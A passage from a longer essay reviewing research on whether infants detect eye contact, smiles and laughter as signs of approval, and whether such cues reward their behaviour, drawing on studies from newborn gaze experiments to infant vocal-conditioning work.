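Eye contact seems to help infants recognise a face later. Guellaï and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, showed newborns a talking woman who looked either at them or to the side, then tested them with photographs of her and a stranger. After direct gaze, 10 of 12 babies looked longer at the woman they had seen, compared with 4 of 12 after averted gaze. The later experiment with the faraway look gave a similar result, with 12 of 16 babies compared with 6 of 16.

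The simplest explanation is that babies remember a face better the longer they look at it. In the later experiment, the direct-gaze group had watched the woman for nearly twice as long before the test, and Guellaï and colleagues accept that this may account for the difference. This would still be a useful effect of eye contact, but it wouldn't require a special signal to the cortex.

Speech may matter as well. An earlier study by the same group found that newborns did not recognise a woman who had looked at them in silence. However, *Direct gaze may modulate face recognition in newborns* (Farroni, 2011) reported that newborns recognised a face after direct gaze but not after averted gaze, in an experiment that varied only gaze. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* describes the effect in older infants too: eight-month-olds recognised a face from a new angle only if it had looked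 at them the first time.

Eye contact may also affect whether infants look where somebody else looks. Beier and Spelke describe a rudimentary form of gaze following in newborns, and by four months infants reliably shift their attention in the direction a person's eyes move. In experiments by Farroni's group, a period of direct gaze beforehand was important for this shift. In 2008, Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that six-month-olds followed a woman's gaze to an object only if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in the sing-song voice adults use with babies.

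Csibra and György Gergely explain such results with their theory of natural pedagogy. They argue that humans evolved to teach one another, and that infants are born ready to treat certain signals as attempts to communicate with them. Eye contact is one of these "ostensive" signals, along with infant-directed speech and responses that depend on what the infant does. After such a signal, an infant expects to learn something that applies beyond the object in front of her. If the theory is right, a baby takes eye contact to be about her in the fairly strong sense that she treats what follows as meant for her.

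Critics think that eye contact works merely by getting the infant's attention. Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014) had an actress shiver before she looked at an object. Shivering is eye-catching but doesn't address anyone, and six-month-olds still followed her gaze. Gredebäck and colleagues (2018) tested 94 infants of the same age and also found gaze following without ostensive signals. These results seriously undermine the claim that infants follow gaze only when someone has addressed them. Being addressed may still help, but there is much less reason to think that six-month-olds understand eye contact as an invitation to learn.

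### Why a stare is ambiguous

Detecting eye contact, however accurately, isn't enough to detect approval. A mother admiring her daughter and a stranger about to shout at the girl would both look at her. Johnson and colleagues point out that direct gaze is a sign of aggression in many species, while in humans it often accompanies friendly communication. An animal could therefore benefit from noticing it, either to escape from a predator or to respond to a companion. A newborn's preference for direct gaze is some evidence that she doesn't find it threatening, but doesn't establish that she enjoys it.

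Bodily reactions in adults don't settle the question either. Guellaï and colleagues cite studies in which direct gaze changed adults' heart rate and skin conductance, and take these changes as signs of arousal, but people become aroused both when pleased and when alarmed.

Adults also differ in how much eye contact they want. Binetti and colleagues (2016) showed visitors to a London museum videos of an actor looking at them for different lengths of time, and on average the visitors were most comfortable with a little over three seconds. Culture affects how people interpret a direct look. Akechi and colleagues (2013) found that Japanese adults rated a face that made eye contact as angrier and less approachable than Finnish adults did. So a learner who treated every look as approval would often be wrong, and how often would depend partly on where she grew up.

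Something else has to determine whether attention is welcome, and facial expression is the obvious candidate. Young infants respond to the combination of expression and gaze. In *Young Infants' Neural Processing of Objects Is Affected by Eye Gaze Direction*, infants saw a fearful or neutral face looking at an object, and then saw the object alone. Their brains responded more strongly to the object if the face had been fearful. When a different object followed, the expression made no difference, so the fearful face had not just made the infants more alert to everything. The effect depended on both the expression and what the face was looking at, though the stronger response could mean that the infants found the object interesting rather than dangerous.

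Eye contact may affect how newborns respond to pleasant expressions. *Face Processing in Early Development* reports that newborns preferred a happy face when it looked at them, but not when it looked away.

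## Smiles and laughter: detecting that someone is pleased

A mother who looks at her daughter and smiles is probably pleased, and adults can usually see this at a glance. It is harder to establish whether infants can see it too, partly because producing a smile is easily confused with recognising one. An infant recognises a smile when she treats it as different from other expressions on somebody else's face. Only recognition could help her detect that a partner is pleased, but far more is known about production because anybody can see a baby smile.

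Babies' own smiles still matter for learning to detect that someone is pleased. If babies tend to smile when they feel good, and tend to see other people smiling at the same moments, they could learn to associate smiles with feeling good.

### From sleep smiles to social smiles

Newborns smile mostly in their sleep. Messinger and Fogel (2007), in *The Interactive Development of Social Smiling*, put the rate at about one smile every five minutes during rapid-eye-movement sleep and drowsiness. These smiles have no obvious outside cause, but some look surprisingly mature. The muscle that lifts the corners of the lips contracts fairly strongly, and the muscles around the eyes tighten, which many researchers regard as the mark of a sincere smile in adults. Structures below the cortex probably produce these smiles, since doctors have described them in a baby with microcephaly, a condition in which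 the brain is abnormally small. Young chimpanzees also smile in their sleep.

So the smiling movement is inborn. But a sleeping baby isn't responding to anyone, and her smile isn't evidence that she can recognise a smile on someone else's face.

The psychiatrist Peter Wolff tracked how infants come to smile at events in the outside world. In the first week, none of the sounds, sights, touches or bouncing he tried made them smile reliably. By the end of the second week, half of them smiled regularly at a human voice when awake. By the fourth week, most smiled at several kinds of sound, though a voice worked best. At five weeks, a voice and a face together worked better than either alone, and by eight weeks the infants smiled only after making visual contact with their mother's face.

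Newborns turn their eyes towards faces within an hour of birth, but faces were the last cue to make them smile. Whatever circuit turns their eyes therefore does not make them smile as well, at least not at first.

Most estimates put the start of social smiling at six to eight weeks, the range given in *Smiling in time*, and infants smile more dependably in face-to-face play by four months. Before an early social smile, an infant often knits her brow and stares at her mother's face for 3 to 20 seconds, then her brow relaxes and she smiles. Some psychologists think the smile comes from a release of tension when she recognises what she is looking at. If they are right, the first social smiles express pleasure at making sense of a face, and an infant can smile this way without noticing whether her mother is pleased with her.

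### Maturation and culture

Babies born early make it possible to separate the effects of age and experience. According to Messinger and Fogel, the start of social smiling depends on the time since conception, in preterm and full-term infants alike. A baby born eight weeks early has already had eight weeks of voices and faces by her due date. If this experience determined when she first smiled at people, she would start about as long after birth as any other baby. Pregnancy, Birth and Baby's advice to parents, *growth and development for premature babies*, also counts from the due date, listing smiling at one to two months of "corrected" age.

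This suggests that the nervous system has to reach a certain maturity before social smiling can begin, although Messinger and Fogel want more research on this. The comparison doesn't show whether maturity would be enough without company, because both preterm and full-term babies normally have plenty of people around them. But seeing faces isn't essential, because blind babies smile at familiar voices.

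The best evidence on the role of experience comes from two very different ways of looking after babies. *A cross-cultural comparison of the development of the social smile* (Wörmann, Holodynski and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 middle-class mothers and their infants in the German city of Münster with 24 mothers and infants from a Nso farming village in Cameroon. Mothers like those in Münster spend a lot of time face to face with their babies and hope for a smile at about two months. Nso mothers rely more on body contact and want a calm baby. They attach little importance to infant smiles and expect expressions of pleasure only at around seven months. The researchers asked the mothers to behave as they normally would, filmed them with their infants at 6 and 12 weeks, and coded three minutes of film at each age.

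| | Münster, 6 weeks | Nso, 6 weeks | Münster, 12 weeks | Nso, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time infant smiled at mother | 1.8% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Infants who smiled at mother at all | 15% | 17% | 70% | 25% |
| Time infant looked at mother | 31% | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| Time mother smiled at infant | 21% | 29% | 40% | 29% |

Infants in both groups smiled little at six weeks, and about equally. At twelve weeks, the Münster infants smiled at their mothers more than six times as much as the Nso infants did. Both groups had become more alert to a similar degree, so sleepiness among the Nso infants doesn't explain the difference. Wörmann and colleagues conclude that maturation alone cannot explain the social smile. They think mothers and infants in Münster amplify each other's smiles by copying them.

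The table suggests that much of the gap arose simply because the Münster infants looked at their mothers more, for about four times as long as the Nso infants at 12 weeks. Average smiling time was about a quarter of average looking time for the Münster infants and about 15% for the Nso infants. This rough calculation from group averages reduces a sixfold difference to less than a twofold one. When infants did smile, the groups did not differ reliably in how strongly they smiled.

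The study also can't establish whether the mothers' smiles caused the infants' smiles. The researchers had hoped to trace the influence in both directions over time, but there was too little smiling at six weeks. The families also differed in education and in how many were having a first child, as well as in their ideas about babies.

Even so, culture evidently affects how much infants smile, but it may have much less effect on when they become able to. Nso infants do start to smile, and smiling later becomes common among them. *Similarities and differences in the functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, which compares how macaque and British mothers interact with their infants, reports that the first social smiles appear at around six weeks in both Western and non-Western groups and that differences between cultures appear afterwards.

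An older finding from Israel is harder to interpret. In 1982 Elizabeth Anisfeld reported that Sephardi infants began to smile socially about a month before Ashkenazi infants. Messinger and Fogel take this as a possible sign of inherited differences in timing, but Wörmann and colleagues point out that the Sephardi families were poorer and that Anisfeld did not look closely at how the mothers behaved.

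### Smiling at masks and dots

By two months, infants smile at faces, even artificial ones. In a 1946 monograph, *The Smiling Response*, René Spitz and Katherine Wolf reported that infents between about three and six months old smiled at almost anyone who faced them and nodded, and also at a mask. The smile faded when the adult turned to show a profile. In 1954 the German psychologist Ahrens reported that infants in their second month would smile at just a card with eye-like dots. As they got older, a stimulus had to look more like a complete face to make them smile.

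In these famous experiments, infants smiled at something like a pair of eyes facing them. Their response has one of the usual signs of being innate, because a crude pattern is enough to trigger it, as a box is enough for a gosling. But the experiments aren't good evidence that infants have an innate smile detector. Infants smiled even at a card with dots for eyes, which has no mouth and cannot look pleased, so they don't smile only in response to signs of pleasure.

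The dots fit better with the evidence on gaze. Wolff's eight-week-olds smiled once they made visual contact with their mother, and Spitz and Wolf's infants stopped smiling when the face turned away. Both groups seem to have been responding to signs that somebody was attending to them.

The experiments also do not establish that the response to dots is innate. Infants in their second month have already spent weeks looking at faces, and one-month-olds look mainly at the eyes and the outline of the head. An infant who had so far learned to recognize a face only as two dark spots facing them would respond to the card as readily as one with an inborn template. Infants became more demanding with age, which is compatible with either explanation.

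Mothers' smiles help to bring out infants' smiles. Messinger and Fogel report that between two and five months infants rarely smile unless their mother first smiles, nods, speaks or does something similar, and often don't smile even then. Since nodding or speaking may also prompt a smile, this doesn't show that the infants have recognised their mother's smile.

### When infants recognise a smile

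In 2007, Farroni and colleagues showed newborns photographs of happy, fearful and neutral faces. In two experiments, they found no sign that the babies could tell a fearful face from a neutral one. In a third, the babies looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one. The team suggested that this preference might reflect the babies' experience in their first few days, when most of the faces they saw were presumably friendly.

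A more basic doubt is that the babies may have preferred one photograph to the other for its contrast. Happy and fearful faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with emotion, such as how wide the eyes are and how much of the teeth shows.

Moving faces are closer than still ones to what babies see in life. In *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth*, two-day-old babies showed no preference between films of a happy face and a disgusted face played side by side, but in a habituation test they noticed when one expression replaced the other. Newborns can therefore probably distinguish some expressions, but these babies didn't show the preference for the happy face that we would expect if a circuit detected pleasure and drew them towards it.

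Imitation would be another sign of recognition, since a baby who copies a smile must have registered something about it. Tiffany Field and her co-workers reported in 1982 that newborns imitate happy, sad and surprised faces. According to Wörmann and colleagues, later studies of newborns did not replicate this finding, although one of them found that six-week-olds copied their mother's smile.

There are also reasons to expect infants to recognize smiles later. At one month they tend to look back and forth between the eyes and the edge of the head, and they start including the mouth only at two months. Before then they spend little time looking at the part of the face that changes most in a smile.

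A smile is also harder to detect than a face. Adults rate photographs of smiling infants as happier when the eyes are narrowed and, less consistently, when the mouth is open. Both features also make a crying face look more distressed, so a detector that relied on them would respond to both delight and misery. To distinguish the two, it would have to register something like which way the corners of the lips are moving, a much finer detail than the three dark blobs of a face.

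The evidence that infants recognize expressions improves from about three months. At three and a half months, infants who hear a happy or sad voice look longer at the face with the matching expression if the voice and face are their mother's, but not if they belong to a woman they don't know. An innate detector should work on any face, so this suggests that infants first learn the expressions of the person they see most.

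Poncet, Leleu and colleagues (2022), in *A neural marker of rapid discrimination of facial expression*, presented pictures in a rapid stream, as Rekow's team did, but every picture showed the same woman, and her expression changed at regular intervals. Infants' brains responded to the change at both three and a half months and seven months, whether the repeated expression was happy, disgusted or neutral. This is good evidence that infants can distinguish these expressions by three and a half months, although they only had to do so on a single face.

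Context seems to help. When researchers played peekaboo with four-month-olds and replaced the usual cheerful expression with an angry, fearful or sad one, the infants showed more interest and surprise. They may have recognised that the new expression was wrong for the game, or just noticed that it differed from the one in earlier rounds.

Infants' looking preferences change in the second half of the first year. *The Relationship between Crawling and Emotion Discrimination in 9- to 10-Month-Old Infants* describes how young infants look longer at happy faces than at fearful ones, while older infants do the reverse. This is probably because fearful faces are rarer in an infant's life and become more informative once she can crawl into danger, not because she has stopped liking smiles.

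Experience with particular kinds of face also affects how infants match expressions to voices. In one study that *Face Experience and the Attentional Bias for Fearful Expressions* reviews, nine-month-olds' brains responded to a mismatch between a happy or sad face and the accompanying voice only when the face was of the infant's own race. In another, four- and six-month-olds could match macaque expressions to macaque calls, but eight- and ten-month-olds could not. The second finding suggests that young infants can match faces and voices in some general way, perhaps by their timing, before they know what the expressions mean.

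There is no single age at which infants recognise smiles. They may distinguish some expressions within days of birth. By three and a half months they match a happy face to a happy voice if both are their mother's, and after the fourth month they distinguish pleasure from displeasure more dependably.

### An innate smile detector or a learned one

Current evidence suggests that infants learn to recognise smiles rather than inherit a detector for them. Recognition is weak and inconsistent at birth, depends on whose face it is, and changes with the faces an infant is used to. The evidence for innate face detection is much stronger. It comes from babies less than an hour old and from chicks that had never seen a face, and there is no comparable evidence for smiles.

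The main counterargument is that an innate detector could mature late. When infants start to smile socially seems to depend largely on time since conception, and the detector might develop the same way. Researchers could test this by giving preterm infants the recognition tasks and checking whether success depends on time since conception or time since birth. Until then, a late-maturing detector remains possible, but it is hard to reconcile with infants' better performance with their own mothers at three and a half months.

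Many infants live in conditions that would make learning fairly easy. In the industrialised societies where most of the research has been done, infants smile for about 20% of the time they spend face to face with a parent. An infant's smile usually makes her mother smile within about two seconds. The mother rarely stops first, and an infant who looks away usually stops smiling soon afterwards. Messinger and Fogel conclude that an infant's typical experience of smiling is of smiling with somebody else.

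An infant therefore repeatedly sees a particular facial expression while she is in a good mood. To learn the link, she needs to look at faces, feel pleasure and notice what occurs together. By four months she is using what she has learned. Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015), in *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, found that infants of that age timed their smiles in a way that lengthened the periods when only the mother was smiling.

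The Nso infants are a problem for the simplest version of this explanation. They had far fewer of these exchanges at 12 weeks, yet they still grow up in a community where people smile. Perhaps a few pairings are enough, or perhaps smiles also get linked to other pleasures, such as being held. Comparing how well Nso and German infants recognise smiles would help, but Wörmann and colleagues measured only how much the infants smiled.

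If infants do learn to recognise smiles, a smile can't strictly be the anchor for a sense of approval, because an anchor is a hardwired detector. The smile would be a learned cue that got its meaning from something more basic, though it could still be very useful in later learning. An account that starts from an innate response to smiles would then need a different starting point, perhaps touch or the human voice.

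### Laughter in infants and apes

Laughter is a promising candidate because a baby can hear it without looking at anyone. It's also more distinctive than a smile, which differs from other expressions only in the position of a few small features.

Infants start to laugh at three to four months, roughly two months after their first social smiles. After four months they laugh more often and for longer, in response to tickling, social games, and objects that vanish and reappear. Over the same period, their laughs become closer in length to their mothers'. In the second year, when mother and child laugh together, they start and stop closer and closer in time. These findings concern how infants produce laughter, and the growing match between mother and child suggests that each pair develops its own habits.

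The capacity to laugh is very probably inherited. When tickled, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans open their mouths and make a series of huffing sounds. In 2009 Marina Davila-Ross and colleagues recorded the sounds that young apes and human infants made when tickled, and built a family tree from the acoustic features. It matched the tree that biologists had worked out from genes, with human laughter closest to that of chimpanzees and bonobos. The match is much easier to explain if these species inherited laughter from a common ancestor and it then changed gradually than if each learned or invented it separately.

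In 2010 Disa Sauter and colleagues tested whether people recognize emotional sounds from another culture. They played short sounds to English listeners and to Himba people living in remote villages in northern Namibia. Each listener heard a brief story about an emotion and chose which of two sounds went with it. Both groups matched the other's laughter to a story about amusement. They did equally well with several negative emotions, such as fear and disgust, but most of the other positive sounds were not recognized across the two cultures.

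Laughter seems to be the most widely understood vocal sign of pleasure, but these listeners were adults who had heard people laugh all their lives. If people everywhere inherit the same laugh, they can also learn what it means from those around them, so recognition across cultures is weak evidence of an innate detector. The experiment's story was also about being tickled, so the listeners may have recognised the sound of someone being tickled without taking it as a general sign of a good mood.

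In the most relevant study of infants, Athena Vouloumanos and Gregory Bryant (2019) played five-month-olds recordings of two people laughing together. Some pairs were friends and others had just met. The infants listened longer to the friends. A second experiment suggested that the infants expected friends' laughter to go with friendly behavior between two people.

If this holds up, infants get information about relationships from laughter before they can understand conversation. The result might have a simpler explanation, however, because friends tend to laugh more excitedly than strangers do, and infants may just prefer livelier sounds. The second experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Five-month-olds have also been hearing laughter since about birth, so the study can't show whether the sensitivity is innate or learned.

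### Why people laugh and smile

One way to find out what a cue indicates is to ask why it evolved. In *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* (2022), the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that smiles and laughs began as imitations of the protective reaction to being startled. When a loud noise startles someone, the muscles around the eyes can start to contract within five milliseconds. The cheeks bunch upwards to shield the eyes, which lifts the upper lip and exposes the teeth. The shoulders rise, the torso curls forward and the arms come in over the belly.

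Graziano argues that smiling evolved from a defensive flinch. When one monkey advances on another, the second monkey flinches, and a frightened, low-ranking animal flinches more. It can't safely suppress the reflex, so the flinch reveals its fear and low rank. The advancing monkey has little to gain by fighting a rival that is already giving way, so natural selection favours monkeys that ease off when they see a big flinch. Once they do, the weaker monkey benefits from producing a slower, exaggerated copy of the flinch even when nothing is about to hit it. Graziano compares this to the stick insect, which evolved to look like a twig because of the effect on birds.

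Smiling is widely accepted to have descended from a gesture of submission, and Graziano added the link to the reflexes. Messinger and Fogel describe the related display in chimpanzees, which silently bare their teeth, often at a more dominant animal. The display means roughly "I mean you no harm", and chimpanzees have also come to use it as a friendly gesture. The original display was therefore a sign of fear or deference, with no obvious connection to being pleased.

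Graziano speculates that laughter began in play fighting. In his account, when one animal gets past another's guard and touches its belly or neck, the second animal produces an exaggerated defensive reaction, including the burst of air that a blow would force from the lungs. This reaction makes the attacker pull back before anyone gets hurt, and also rewards the attacker for a skilful move. Laughter could then have spread to other situations, so that an audience now rewards a comedian for a joke that catches them off guard.

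This laugh is close to approval, because it depends on what the other animal has just done and encourages that animal to do it again. But in Graziano's account, the animal that laughs has just lost a point and laughs to protect itself, so it need not feel warmly towards its attacker.

The evidence for the theory is mostly the resemblance between the movements. The theory explains some details that other accounts leave out, such as why people clutch their bellies when they laugh hard, why tickling works best on vulnerable parts of the body, and why extreme laughter looks so much like crying. However, resemblance is weak evidence of a shared origin because a face has a limited number of muscles. Many mammals also have a "play face", with an open mouth and covered teeth, which may have come from gentle biting. Apes make this face when they huff in response to tickling, so laughter may have come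 more from play biting than from flinching.

In a 2023 essay on laughter, Byrnes proposed instead that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem trigger laughter when they receive some evidence of danger together with stronger evidence of safety, in a social setting. When a father chases his daughter, the pursuit by someone much larger is evidence of danger, but she knows who he is, which is stronger evidence of safety. On this account, her laughter is an innate signal of play that helps both of them avoid mistaking the chase for a real attack. The proposal explains tickling and peekaboo well, and it extends to jokes if a social or imagined threat can count as a danger. It is a conjecture about circuits that nobody has yet identified.

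The two accounts agree that laughter first served to regulate play. Chimpanzee play lasts longer when both partners show the play face, which gives this idea some support. If the accounts are right, an infant who hears laughter has good evidence that the situation is safe and that somebody is enjoying it, but much weaker evidence that she has done anything well.

### Smiling and laughing without approving

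Detecting a smile is not enough to detect approval, because people smile for different reasons. Paula Niedenthal and her colleagues distinguish three functions of smiles. A reward smile expresses pleasure and encourages the other person to carry on. An affiliative smile reassures someone or keeps a relationship friendly, as when a man smiles after stepping on a stranger's foot. A dominance smile asserts superiority, like the smirk of someone who has just won an argument. The three types also look different, and dominance smiles tend to be lopsided.

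Of the reward, affiliative and dominance smiles, only the reward smile comes close to expressing approval, and even that may be a response to something else. People can give an affiliative smile to someone who has done nothing to earn it, and a dominance smile conveys the opposite of approval.

An infant might in principle learn to tell the types of smile apart by their shape. The most studied difference is whether the eyes narrow. In one experiment, ten-month-olds were more likely to smile with narrowed eyes when their mother approached them smiling, and to smile without narrowing their eyes when an expressionless stranger approached. Some researchers conclude that only smiles with narrowed eyes express joy.

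Messinger and Fogel doubt that smiles divide sharply into joyful and merely social kinds. When they measured the smiles of mothers and infants, the eyes narrowed as a smile got stronger and relaxed as it weakened. It would be strange if a single smile kept switching between the two kinds. In infants, they think, the narrowing mainly reflects how intense the pleasure is. Narrowed eyes are therefore useful for estimating how pleased someone is, but not for discovering what she is pleased about. Adults can also produce a convincing smile on purpose.

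Laughter has the same problem in a more painful form. A boy slips and falls in the mud, and everyone around him laughs. They are present, paying attention to him and enjoying themselves, and they are laughing because of what he just did. All four conditions from the cot example seem to hold, yet nobody approves of him. The conditions leave out that approval is a positive feeling towards the person, whereas the onlookers' pleasure is at his expense.

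Graziano suggests that people evolved to treat laughter as a reward in some contexts and a punishment in others, and notes that the two sounds are nearly identical. Small differences in tone and expression help, but a listener mostly has to rely on the situation. The boy in the mud needs to know that falling over is embarrassing, and whether the people laughing are his friends. A four-month-old baby knows neither and will probably enjoy the laughter whatever caused it.

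## Whether a smile or a look rewards behaviour

To find out whether a smile, a look or a laugh rewards a baby's behaviour, an experimenter has to make it depend on something she does and see whether she does it more often. Showing that she enjoys laughter isn't enough, because she can enjoy it without doing anything to hear it.

Suppose a father smiles whenever his daughter coos, and she coos more. The smiles may have rewarded her cooing, or they may have put her in a talkative mood and so elicited it, which is psychologists' term for bringing out a response directly. If they only elicited it, she would have cooed just as much if he had smiled at random. A smile rewards cooing only if she coos more when smiles follow her coos than when she gets as many smiles regardless of what she does.

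### Conditioning infants' voices

Brackbill's early study, *Extinction of the Smiling Response in Infants* (1958), examined how infants' smiling declines once it is no longer rewarded, and how this depends on the earlier schedule of rewards. Smiling is awkward to use in a test of reward because an adult's smile, nod or voice can directly make an infant smile. Several other teams rewarded infants' sounds instead.

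The best known of these experiments is by Rheingold, Gewirtz and Ross (1959), who tested 21 infants aged about three months. *Autoshaping Infant Vocalizations* (Myers, 1981) describes the procedure. For two days, an adult leaned over each infant with an expressionless face. For the next two days, she responded to every sound by smiling, touching the infant and saying "tsk, tsk, tsk". Then she went back to the expressionless face for two days. The infants vocalised more while she responded, and their rate of vocalising fell almost to its earlier level when she stopped.

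Hafen (2011), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Adult Social Interaction on Infant Vocalizations*, points out that the infants got no friendly attention on the comparison days. The attention may therefore have elicited more sounds rather than rewarded them.

Weisberg (1963) tried to separate the two explanations by dividing 33 three-month-olds into six groups. In one group, an adult smiled, said "yeah" and stroked the infant's chin each time the infant vocalised. Another group got the same attention on a fixed timetable. Two groups heard a door chime, either after their own sounds or on a timetable, while an adult sat by expressionless. The remaining infants had an unresponsive adult or nobody in front of them. Infants vocalised most when friendly attention followed their sounds, and Weisberg concluded that neither the chime nor attention on a timetable had much effect.

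### The case for elicitation

Kathleen Bloom challenged these results in the 1970s. According to Myers, she objected that Weisberg had not given his groups equal amounts of stimulation, and that only one of the five infants he rewarded with attention showed both a substantial rise and a later fall in vocalising. She also thought a blank-faced adult was a bad baseline. In a 1977 experiment, she found that infants vocalised less in front of an unresponsive adult, whereas infants who were alone during the baseline showed no such drop. If a blank face makes infants go quiet, some of the increase in the earlier studies was only a return to their usual level.

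Bloom and Esposito (1975) ran a better-controlled test. Eight infants of about three months got friendly attention after each sound they made. Another eight were each paired with an infant in the first group and got attention whenever that infant did, regardless of their own behaviour. Both groups vocalised more during the attention and less afterwards, and whether the attention depended on their sounds made no clear difference. Masataka (1993) also found no significant difference in effect between attention that followed infants' sounds and attention that did not.

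A weakness of this method is that frequent attention will sometimes follow a sound by chance and may reward it. To avoid this, an experimenter can give attention only when the infant has been quiet. The infant should then vocalise less than when attention follows her sounds if attention is a reward, but about as much if it merely elicits sounds.

Bloom and Esposito ran a similar experiment with 12 infants. In one period an adult gave the infant steady attention, and in another she withheld it for five seconds after each sound the infant made. The infants were about equally vocal in both periods. This is good evidence that attention elicited the sounds rather than rewarding them, unless the infants needed more time to learn that their sounds interrupted the attention.

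Poulson (1983) got the opposite result. She followed individual infants and compared attention that came after sounds with attention that came only after silence. Infants vocalised consistently more when attention followed their sounds, although the amount of attention was comparable in both conditions. She found the same in 1988 with infants who had Down syndrome. Pelaez and colleagues (2011) found a similar result when mothers imitated their infants' sounds, though each infant had only one 11-minute session. Hafen tried to show the simpler effect that infants vocalise more with attention than without it, but did not find it consistently. One possible reason she gives is that infants may vocalise because they enjoy hearing themselves.

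Elicitation probably explains much of the increase in the early studies, but it cannot easily explain Poulson's results or findings about which sounds infants make. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, infants whose caregivers responded to their babbling with speech quickly took up the sound patterns of that speech, while infants who heard speech that did not depend on their babbling did not. A talkative mood could make infants babble more, but there is no obvious reason it would lead to a particular kind of babbling only when the speech depends on what the infant does. However, well-timed speech may help infants notice a pattern without rewarding them for copying it.

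### Separating the smile from everything else

Most of these experiments do not isolate the effect of a smile, because the adult also spoke to the infant and touched her. Schwartz, Rosenberg and Brackbill (1970) tested the components separately. After each sound, an infant got a smile and a nod, a recorded "nice baby", or a rub on the stomach. Myers says that all of them increased vocalising. Hafen also reports an increase for each, but says the average increase for single components only approached statistical significance. The comparison was again with an adult who looked on impassively, so the smile may have elicited the sounds rather than rewarded them.

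The evidence that a look is a reward is even weaker. In the typical experiment, the adult looked at the infant during the baseline and afterwards, so being looked at did not depend on anything the infant did. The baseline is a rough test of gaze without friendliness, and Bloom found that it made infants quieter.

Eye contact could still make other rewards work better. *Eye contact as a setting event for infant learning* (Bloom, 1974) treats it as a "setting event", a background condition that affects how an infant responds to something else. Todd and Palmer (1968) found a result compatible with this idea. They played a recorded voice for five seconds after each sound an infant made. This increased vocalising in infants who were alone, and increased it more in infants with an adult leaning over the cot. However, the adult appeared only during the rewarded phase, so her arrival may itself have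 encouraged the infants to vocalise.

In everyday life, a smile can reward an infant's sounds only if it tends to follow them. Hafen describes a 2006 study in which ten mothers responded within two seconds to 73% of their infants' sounds. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the mothers spoke to or touched the infants anyway, so Hafen measured attention both after sounds and overall in three day-care classrooms. In one classroom, infants got attention in 49% of the five-second intervals after a sound, compared with 41% of all intervals. In the other two, attention was less common after a sound than overall (21% compared with 27%, and 13% compared with 21%), so infants there had little chance to learn that their sounds bring attention.

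### Smiling at a mobile

Infants also learn to control things that have no face. Williams and Corbetta (2016), in *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*, studied 35 infants under three months old who could not yet reach for objects. For two weeks, some infants practised with a toy that moved and made a noise only when they touched it. Others had a toy that moved and made a noise all the time, and a third group had no practice. Infants with the responsive toy came to touch it more than the other groups did, while those with the constantly moving toy touched it no more than infants who had not practised. The evidence that the movement and noise rewarded touching is therefore clearer than the evidence that a smile rewards behaviour.

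A responsive object may also please infants. In *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, Watson, Hayes and Vietze describe an eight-month-old girl whose development was at the level of a baby of about six weeks. When she kicked a pressure-sensitive pillow, a mobile turned above her. She learned to work the mobile, and at about the same time began to smile at it and at her mother, which she had not done before. She later also learned to control displays with her arm and head, and seemed to use one movement to get access to the effects of another.

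Infants may enjoy having control rather than seeing a face. A baby whose coos make its mother smile can control her as it can control a mobile, and it may smile at both for the same reason. Piaget similarly explained some infant smiles as signs of pleasure in mastering something.

But a single case is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The girl's developmental age was about that at which social smiling begins, so she may have been ready to start anyway. The training also brought her new company and attention. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that she remained severely delayed.

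Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces a summary of two experiments in which infants moved a mobile by kicking and showed negative emotion when kicking no longer worked. They might have been upset at losing control of the mobile or at no longer seeing it move. To find out which, researchers would need to keep the mobile moving regardless of the infant's kicks. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which a person stops responding.

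Weisberg's results seem to count against the idea that only control matters. Some infants in his study controlled a chime as fully as others controlled an adult's attention, but the chime had little effect. However, they heard it in front of an expressionless adult, and Bloom's evidence suggests that this would have made them quieter. A chime may also be a dull reward, and infants in other experiments did vocalise more when their sounds had non-social effects.

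Infants may treat a person differently from a mobile because a person's responses are less regular. Bahrick and Watson (1985) suggest that a baby may use perfect contingency, such as she gets from her reflection in a mirror, to recognise that she is seeing herself, and imperfect contingency to recognise that the source is something else. Vernetti, Senju and colleagues' *Simulating interaction* (2017) used faces that responded to where toddlers looked. Autistic toddlers turned to predictable faces and showed pleasure at them much as other toddlers did, but sought rewards in an unusual way when the faces' behaviour varied.

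The most informative experiment would compare four groups of infants. One group would control when a smiling face appeared, and another would control when an equally interesting object appeared. The other two groups would see the same face or object at times they could not influence. If only control matters, infants should enjoy controlling the face and the object equally. If smiles have value of their own, infants should also enjoy a smile they did nothing to produce. They may well enjoy both control and smiles, which a parent normally provides together.

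### Rewarding from the start or through experience

If smiles are rewards, they may be primary rewards, or they may have become rewarding because milk, warmth and comfort so often followed them. Many psychologists treat money as the standard example of a learned reward. A smile could get its value in the same way, since the person who smiles at a baby is usually about to feed her or pick her up.

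The evidence that infants have to learn to recognise smiles does not show whether they also have to learn to value them. An infant might need three months to tell a smile from other expressions, and then find it pleasant even if it had never been paired with another reward. At least for the pedal-treading chicks, a sight was rewarding in itself.

Vernetti, Smith and Senju (2017), in *Gaze-contingent reinforcement learning reveals incentive value of social signals*, tried to separate the two possibilities in 64 three-year-olds and 64 adults. Each participant saw two women's faces, or two discs with arrows on them, on either side of a picture of a television. When looked at, one woman smiled, said "hello" and turned towards the television, while the other frowned, said "hum" and turned away. The discs responded comparably, with a bright "ding" or a dull "dong". Looking at one of the pair led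 to six seconds of a cartoon, and looking at the other to a blank screen.

When the smiling woman led to the cartoon, both children and adults soon learned to look at her first. When the frowning woman led to it, they learned more slowly, and children did better than chance only in the third of four blocks of trials. With the discs, it made no difference whether the cheerful or the gloomy one led to the cartoon. Vernetti and colleagues think people have learned to expect good things after a smile. If the smile had been pleasant in itself, they argue, participants should have come to prefer the smiling woman even when she led to a blank screen, but they did not.

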